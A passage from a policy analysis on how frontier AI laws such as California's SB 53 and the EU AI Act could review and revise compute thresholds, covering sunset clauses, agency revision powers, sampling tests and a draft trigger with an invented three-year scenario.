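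Officials had understandable reasons for avoiding such reviews. Some said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. McCray and colleagues add that a rule is harder to enforce if everyone expects it to change, and they suspect that many companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one. But scheduling a review can encourage the research it will need, because researchers and funders have little reason to study a question that officials consider settled. Congress, for example, paid for extensive research on fine particles with the coming reviews of the fine-particle standard in mind.

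SB 53's yearly review is a commitment of this kind, and the law also provides some evidence through developers' reports. Almost all of those reports come from developers above the threshold, so they could help show that the threshold is too low, but the department will have to look elsewhere for signs that it is too high.

A sunset clause is harder to ignore than a review clause, but it doesn't guarantee a serious review either. In Gersen's examples, Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, and in 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the expiring provisions of the Patriot Act, the antiterrorism law passed after the attacks of September 2001. Neither the lapse nor the renewal proves that legislators studied how the law had worked.

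Some expiry dates have little to do with review. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives the example of the 2017 tax cuts, which were projected to cost $1.5 trillion with their expiry dates and $2.2 trillion without them. In 2025 Congress made most of the cuts for individuals permanent before they expired. State legislatures also use sunset reviews to take influence over agencies away from the governor, according to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*.

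Kysar (2011) concludes that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt is more positive about sunset laws in American states. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of a 2025 study he wrote with a colleague, he reports the most consistent gains where a whole agency would expire. Sunsets on individual rules helped only if legislators examined the rules seriously and the rules would lapse without a vote. Otherwise the expiry dates became symbolic. The study looked at economic effects, so it is weak evidence about whether a sunset would lead to a better safety threshold.

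Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on the permanent policy that would return if it expired, and on whether the legislators with decisive votes could accept that policy. How well the law has worked may not matter. If SB 53's duties expired, California would again have no such duties, which many developers would gladly accept. Those developers could then demand a weaker law as a condition of renewal. A sunset clause that restored a stricter threshold would shift that bargaining power to people who want the duties to continue.

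Sponsors might still add a sunset clause to make an AI law easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres tested this idea by having 1,639 American adults each read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on public health insurance for people with low incomes. Some versions had no sunset, some had a fixed end date and some would expire depending on an evaluation. The sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were not legislators and none of the laws concerned AI, but the result gives reason to doubt that a sunset clause will add much support.

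### Notice and models already trained

Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a threshold that changes halfway through a run can impose duties they did not budget for. Advance notice gives them time to prepare but makes the threshold less accurate. If the appropriate threshold changes by a factor of three each year, one set six months ahead will be off by a factor of about 1.7 when it takes effect.

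Companies need notice mainly when a threshold falls, since they need little time to stop filing reports when it rises. The 180-day wait in the FRONTIER Act would apply to increases, so it would mainly give other people time to object. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommend regularly scheduled reviews so that companies know when a change might come. They also want the agency to have enough staff to make quick changes between reviews.

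Exempting existing projects can make companies more willing to accept regular revision. Morgan and his colleagues (2014) proposed that the EPA revisit its standard for carbon capture and storage, which keeps carbon dioxide underground, every eight years. An industry group was alarmed and asked for certainty, but it accepted the plan after learning that operating licences already issued would not change unless they involved a major risk.

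A law could similarly exempt models that have already been trained, but the case is weaker. A licensed storage site has already been officially examined, while a model that fell below the old threshold may never have been, and lowering the threshold is meant to bring such models under scrutiny. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a narrower exemption for models that have been in use for months without materially contributing to the risk in question. This works better for common harms than for rare catastrophes, since a few months without incident provide little evidence about the risk of a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

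Which models a new threshold covers also depends on the cut-off date. Suppose a company begins a run of 4 × 10^25 operations in January 2028. In March an agency announces that the threshold will fall from 10^26 to 10^25 on 1 September, and the company releases the model in October. If the new threshold applies to models released after 1 September, the company is covered. If it applies only to runs begun after that date, the company is exempt, but so is any competitor that rushes to start a large run in August. Exempting only runs that began before the March announcement would protect the first company without giving competitors a reason to rush.

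Some duties make sense for any model still in use. After training has finished, a developer can still report incidents, protect the model's weights and publish test results, but it's too late to do a pre-training risk assessment. The EU gave providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 51 has no similar rule for models that a lower threshold would newly cover, so the Commission would need to deal with them in the delegated act.

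If a US agency lowered an AI threshold in 2028, it probably couldn't fine a company for failing to file a report in 2027, but it could require that company to report new incidents involving the same model. In Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly authorised it to. The case arose because the US health department had applied new limits on hospital payments in 1984, backdated them to 1981 and tried to recover the difference.

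### Duties that begin later

Under some proposals, a legislature would pass a law now, but its duties would take effect only once a technical condition is met. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests waiting until AI systems can do most of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that compliance should become cheaper as AI improves.

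One proposed example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that could help amateurs engineer a pathogen. It would apply to models trained with more than $10 million worth of compute that raise an amateur's chance of success by 50% or cut the cost by 50%. Checking for this now requires human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could do the checking. The system would need false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% and have to be available to every covered firm for no more than $10,000 per model. All these figures are placeholders.

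A compute or revenue threshold confines compliance costs to firms that can probably afford them, whereas this condition would cap the cost for every firm. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect it to encourage companies to develop compliance tools, because there would be a market for them. But the companies best able to build the tool may be the ones that would owe the duty, and they could delay the duty by not building the tool or by charging $11,000 for it.

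The accuracy condition would also be very hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to try it on about 300 of them, and it would have to catch every one. Testers couldn't reach that number by making variants of a few models, because the variants would be too similar to count as separate tests. If the Secretary insisted on that level of proof, the law might never take effect.

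O'Keefe and Frazier accept that duties could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools for automating compliance. They also concede that AI can't automate some duties, such as guarding a data centre or waiting six months before releasing a model's weights. In their example, no duty exists by default until the Secretary acts. Parliament and the Council rejected a similar trigger for the EU's high-risk rules in favour of fixed dates.

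A legislature could combine the two approaches by starting the duty one month after the Secretary's finding or on 1 January 2029, whichever came first. It could also start the duty immediately if a government evaluation found that a model already gave amateurs that much help. Companies would then have a reason to build the tool before the deadline, because after that date they would have to comply even without it.

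## Designing the revision procedure so that the indicator stays valid

A review deadline does little unless somebody has the power to change the threshold and the evidence to choose a better one. A legislature can keep that power, ask an agency for recommendations, let an agency change the threshold with or without fixed bounds, or write a formula for the threshold into the law.

Amending the statute raises the fewest legal questions, and it isn't always slow. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it and dropped two parts of the definition. An agency with power over only a single number could not have dropped them. But the governor and the legislature already wanted those changes. Nothing makes legislators revisit a threshold when nobody is pressing them to, and Congress left the merger-reporting threshold at $15 million for over twenty years.

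### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update three definitions. The legislature decides whether to make the changes. The section, reproduced on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, sets a separate aim for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones.

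The department must consider stakeholder input, the thresholds in international standards and federal rules, how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow, so a federal threshold of 10^25 operations would probably become California's recommendation too.

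These last three considerations favour compute over test results, because test results come only after training. The department could therefore follow its instructions carefully and still recommend a compute threshold after compute had stopped predicting danger. It must also assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes, so it could raise the problem, but it need not estimate how many dangerous models the definition misses.

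Legislators anticipated this gap in a finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. The yearly review is an obvious time to notice that this has happened. But the department is instructed to keep the definition at the frontier, which makes it awkward to recommend covering models behind it.

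No recommendation is known as of early December 2026. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August, and later news coverage does not mention one. The safety proposals that the Governor of California published in November come from the Government Operations Agency and do not replace the department's report. They would make the definitions matter more, though, because they include powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

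The department collected public comments through an online form that closed at the end of May. It asked people not to submit confidential or proprietary information and warned that it might publish their answers under their names. These terms make the review more open, but most of the compute figures and test results it needs are confidential. Under the same law, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for models that companies use internally. Its first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the department's recommendations.

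The department will also need help from outside experts to judge whether a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can assist an attacker. Its existing job is to approve and oversee the state's information technology projects, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* credits this arrangement with making the definitions adaptable, although the legislature must adopt every change. The legislature has no deadline for answering a recommendation and doesn't have to vote on it. It could adopt a rule requiring a vote on each recommendation within a few months. That wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but legislators who disliked a recommendation would have to reject it openly.

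### Bounds, open power and formulas

An agency that may revise the threshold can act without waiting for a legislative session. Arnold and Bernardo think legislators mainly fear that such an agency will stretch a law far beyond its original scope, for example by using rules on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. Numerical bounds prevent this. If the statute allows any threshold between 10^25 and 10^27, a developer whose models stay below 10^25 can ignore the agency's revisions. A purpose clause can also limit updates. Arnold and Bernardo suggest one that would extend updates only to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk.

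An agency that can revise a threshold only within set bounds may reach them quickly. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, an agency that starts at 10^26 and lowers the threshold to match will reach a floor of 10^25 after about 25 months. If it falls sixfold a year, the agency will reach the floor after about 15 months. The agency then has to ask the legislature to lower the floor, which may take as long as amending the threshold directly. The bounds also don't let the agency replace compute with a better indicator.

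The broadest revision power appears in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Its Administrator could modify any of the technical thresholds, including those for developers, chips and computing clusters, to keep protecting against major security risks as algorithms improve. The bill sets no minimum threshold, so the Administrator could lower the thresholds to cover small models with dangerous capabilities. But the bill would also require permits for high-compute training, so a single official could change who needs permission to train a model.

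According to LegiPlex, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had the Government Operations Agency issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. The agency would have had less power than this suggests, because a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. Arnold and Bernardo recall that the final bill allowed no updates except an adjustment for inflation, but the text quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lets the agency set the compute thresholds with no upper or lower limit.

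The bill's cost condition limited that power, because it covered an original model only if the training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. If an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 and the chip runs at 40% of its peak rate, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^24, the bill would not have covered a model trained with 5 × 10^25. If the price of chip time halved, the cost condition would exempt everything below about 1.4 × 10^26. As prices fell, the agency could still have exempted developers by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have brought in few new ones.

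The Center for Data Innovation would give an agency power over the indicator as well. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to consult the private sector, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. This avoids tying the law to compute after compute has stopped being a useful indicator. However, a developer couldn't be sure that the definition covered its model until someone had tested the model, and the companies consulted would help decide which capabilities count.

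A formula updates the threshold on schedule without anyone having to decide. But if the formula is tied to the leading models, the company with the largest training run sets the threshold for everyone else. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and a laboratory increases that run from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27. The law then immediately stops covering every model between those two figures, although none of them has become safer.

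The early version of SB 1047 covered any model expected to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because that standard is tied to a fixed level of ability, the number never needs to be updated. But developers would have had to judge the match themselves using common benchmarks, and a benchmark can't show which model is better when both score close to 100%.

### Depending less on one number

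A law can also limit the harm from a badly set threshold. The EU does this by making its threshold a rebuttable presumption, so a model above it can be exempted. Arnold and Bernardo note that such exemptions can be permanent or temporary, and that the developer, a third party or a regulator can decide them. A temporary exemption from a regulator makes the most sense for a model that its developer keeps improving.

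Rebuttal is slow when companies seek it for many models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If a third of them led to a challenge, the Commission would have to decide 55 cases with an evaluation unit of about 36 people. Successful challenges can also make a bad threshold last longer, since a company that has won an exemption has less reason to campaign for a new one.

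Designation lets officials cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But they have to find the model first, and they may not know it exists because its developer had no duty to report it. A power to name individual models also invites suspicion of favouritism. Publishing the test result behind each designation would let competitors check whether officials treat similar models alike.

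Another approach is to combine several indicators. Bommasani and colleagues recommend training compute only as a cheap first filter, and Arnold and Bernardo would pair it with capability tests. The effect depends on whether a model has to meet either condition or both. Suppose compute and a capability test each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly cover 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If meeting either condition is enough, the rule misses 4% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 19% of harmless ones. Requiring both lowers wrongful coverage to 1% but raises the share of dangerous models missed to 36%.

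| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20% | 10% |
| Compute or the test | 4% | 19% |
| Compute and the test | 36% | 1% |

A trigger that requires any one of several indicators suits a reporting duty, and one that requires all of them suits a suspension. Combining indicators would help less than it would if their errors were independent, which they probably aren't. For instance, a distilled model has a low compute count and may also do badly on a test that its developer runs with little effort, so both indicators could miss it. Each extra indicator also needs its own counting rule and revisions.

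A law can also cover companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for attaching duties to the largest AI developers, identified, for example, by their annual spending on AI research. Much of the risk depends on how a company works, such as how well it guards its weights and what it does with unreleased models. A company also stays covered if its newest model is a small one distilled from a larger one. Anthropic's policy framework and the FRONTIER Act both use AI spending to identify the companies they cover, alongside a compute threshold.

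Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, citing DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by number of employees, while a large company in another industry could be covered merely for trying out AI. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids covering that large company, but it still misses a small laboratory with a dangerous model. It also needs an accounting rule, since a company could move research to an affiliate or argue that its chips are an investment and not a research cost.

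### Testing whether the threshold still works

Officials can check a threshold by testing models on both sides of it. They need both the share of covered models that lack the dangerous capability and the share of uncovered models that have it.

Suppose 40 models are above the threshold and 400 are in the range just below it. An institute tests a random sample of 20 from the first group and 60 from the second. Fifteen of the 20 lack the capability, so the law wrongly covers about 30 of the 40 models above the threshold. Three of the 60 have the capability, so the law misses an estimated 20 of the 400 models in the lower range. With such a small sample, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 4 to 56.

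If the institute had found no dangerous models among the 60, there could still be about 20 among all 400. Random sampling is a weak way to find rare dangerous models. The institute could first run a quick test on all 400, then examine the 50 most capable closely and take a random sample of the rest. It should also examine distilled models and models trained on biological data more thoroughly, since compute is least reliable as an indicator for them. When it estimates the total number of dangerous models, it has to correct for having searched some groups more thoroughly than others.

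The same tests can show when no compute threshold will work. The figures below are invented. Each year the institute tests 30 models from each range.

| Training compute | Dangerous models in the first year | Dangerous models three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 1 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 6 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Above 10^26 | 20 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

In the first year, a threshold of 10^26 separates the models fairly well, since 67% of the models above it are dangerous, compared with 12% of those below. Three years later, the figures are 40% and 30%. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would hardly help, because 37% of the models above it would be dangerous, compared with 27% of those below. At that point the agency needs a different indicator, so a statute should either let the agency adopt one or require it to ask the legislature for one.

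The institute should publish scores as well as yes-or-no results. A law that treats missing one dangerous model as equal to 100 needless reports should set its compute threshold where about one model in 101 is dangerous. Sixty tests of models that size would more likely than not find no dangerous model. But the institute could still see scores rising from year to year and estimate how much less compute a model needs to reach each score. Officials would then have a measure of algorithmic progress in the skill they care about rather than in predicting text.

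All this requires a list of models on both sides of the threshold, their compute, and access to versions without safeguards for testing. Developers hold most of this information, though Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for notable models, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. The main gap is closed models below the threshold. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't cover companies that have never trained a frontier model.

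A small registration duty starting at a hundredth of the main threshold would fill much of this gap. The developer would give only the model's name, its estimated compute and a contact, and would let the institute test the model if it was sampled. Some developers might not register. Bommasani and colleagues cite widespread non-compliance with a New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them. The institute should therefore compare the register with public estimates and cloud companies' records. It could protect confidential compute figures by publishing results only for groups of ten or more models.

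### Who measures and who decides

If one agency runs the tests and sets the threshold, it can choose the tests that support the number it already wants. This is harder if a separate institute runs the tests and publishes the results before the agency decides. The institute reports how common the relevant capability is at each level of compute, and the agency or the legislature decides how much it matters if a model with that capability falls below the threshold.

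If developers pay for the measurement, they can influence it even when the measurer is separate from the agency. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to the news organisation CalMatters. The governor's advisers suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies, so that a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. They also want the state to license auditors and withdraw the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise.

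Two bodies can also blame each other for delay, and an institute with no responsibility for the law may choose tests that interest researchers over the ones the agency needs. A statute can reduce both problems by specifying which capability to measure and setting a deadline for each body. California has divided the work, though it didn't plan the division as a check. The Office of Emergency Services holds the confidential reports, the Department of Technology makes recommendations and the legislature decides, but SB 53 doesn't direct any of them to test a sample of models.

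The agency should need equally good evidence to raise the threshold as to lower it. It should give companies notice when lowering the threshold and allow time for objections before raising it. Before raising it, the agency should also have test results for the models that would no longer be covered.

*Legal Considerations* describes how the US Toxic Substances Control Act applies special rules to any chemical that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of existing chemicals. A frontier AI law could similarly focus on poorly understood models and exempt a group of models once regulators knew enough about it. But a well-understood model can still be dangerous, so the agency should have to show that the models it exempts are safe.

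Some people would make thresholds harder to lower. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a heavier burden of proof before a law first covers open-source systems, because they think today's systems clearly do more good than harm. That can make sense for a group of systems with known benefits. But if a threshold is meant to track a dangerous capability, making it harder to lower would keep it high even as training a model with that capability takes less compute. Making a threshold harder to raise can leave many harmless models covered if progress stalls. Regular measurement, with a duty to respond to the results, limits both problems.

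### A draft trigger

The following draft combines these parts in a reporting duty aimed at biological weapons.

1. **Purpose.** This Act covers foundation models that can give a person without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The threshold follows that capability, whatever the size of the leading models. One missed model weighs as much as ten needless reports.
2. **Trigger.** A developer must report a model to the Agency before release if its training used more than 10^26 operations, counted under the Schedule.
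3. **Measurement.** Every 1 January, starting one year after the Act takes effect, the Institute publishes the level of compute at which one model in eleven has the capability. It also publishes estimates of the models wrongly covered and wrongly missed.
4. **Revision.** By 1 April, after taking public comments, the Agency must adopt the Institute's figure or publish its reasons for choosing another. The threshold must stay between 10^25 and 10^27. A lower threshold takes effect on 1 July and a higher one on 1 October. The Agency may change the Schedule only by the same procedure.
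5. **Default.** If the Agency has not decided by 1 April, the threshold falls to a third of its value on 1 July, but never below 10^25.
6. **Individual models.** The Agency may designate a model below the threshold if the Institute's tests show that it has the capability. It must release a model above the threshold if they show that it does not. Developers may appeal to a court.

The figure in clause 3 follows from the weight of ten in clause 1. If one missed model is as bad as ten needless reports, the threshold should be where the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 10, or one model in eleven. The legislature chooses the weight, and the Institute only has to find the corresponding amount of compute. Clause 4 also covers the Schedule, so that the Agency can't avoid the procedure by changing what counts as training compute. "Substantial help" still needs a definition that testers can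 apply, and the legislature would have to approve one or tell the Institute how to write it.

### Three invented years

This example is invented, including how each institution reacts. Suppose 10^26 operations is the right threshold when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2028. Training efficiency then triples every year, so the right threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 in January 2029, 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2030 and 3.7 × 10^24 in January 2031. On 1 July 2029, a small company releases the weights of a model that has the dangerous capability but needed only 2 × 10^24 operations to train.

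Every design uses the same yearly measurement, and only the draft includes a power to designate models. With a statute alone, legislators do not act until after the small model appears, and their amendment takes effect on 1 January 2031. In the second design, the legislature accepts every recommendation within a year, which is a generous assumption. The agency with open power revises the threshold once on the draft's timetable, then cuts it to 10^24 in response to the small model. The formula divides the threshold by three every January.

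| Design | Changes to the threshold by the end of 2030 | Months in which it was more than three times too high | Threshold on 31 December 2030 | The small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute only | None | 24 | 10^26 | Not covered |
| Agency recommends, legislature decides | 3.3 × 10^25 on 1 January 2030 | 24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| Agency within bounds (the draft) | 3.3 × 10^25 on 1 July 2029; 1.1 × 10^25 on 1 July 2030 | 12 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Designated on 1 September 2029 |
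| Agency with open power | 3.3 × 10^25 on 1 July 2029; 10^24 on 1 January 2030 | 6 | 10^24 | Covered from 1 January 2030 |
| Formula | 3.3 × 10^25 on 1 January 2029; 1.1 × 10^25 on 1 January 2030 | 0 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not covered until 1 January 2032 |

The first two designs are out of date for the same length of time, but by the end of 2030 the statutory threshold is 27 times too high and the recommended one is 9 times too high. The yearly recommendation helps even with a year's delay, but if the legislature ignored it, the second design would do no better than the first.

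The agency with open power catches the small model but also requires many needless reports. If the odds of danger rise in proportion to compute, only about one model in a hundred at 10^24 operations has the capability in January 2030. Covering models of that size means about a hundred needless reports for each dangerous model found, although the legislature accepted only ten. The threshold stays more than three times too low for the whole of 2030. A more patient agency could have used the same power to avoid this, but the law would not have required it to do so.

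The draft handles the small model better because it has a designation clause, which any of the other designs could include. The clause works here because the company released the weights and the Institute could test them within two months. If the company had kept the model for its own use, the Institute might never have learned of it. Neither entity-based coverage nor a lower threshold would help much if the company was small and told no one about the model.

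The formula looks best in the third column because the scenario uses exactly the rate of progress written into the formula. If progress had stopped in January 2029, the right threshold would have stayed at 3.3 × 10^25. The formula would have set the threshold at a third of that level by the end of 2030 and a ninth on 1 January 2031, while the draft's yearly measurement would have kept the threshold where it was.

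The draft also has a problem in January 2031, when the Institute publishes a figure of 3.7 × 10^24 but the Agency can lower the threshold only to 10^25. Lowering it further requires a vote of the legislature, which by then has a published measurement showing that the range it chose in 2028 is too narrow.
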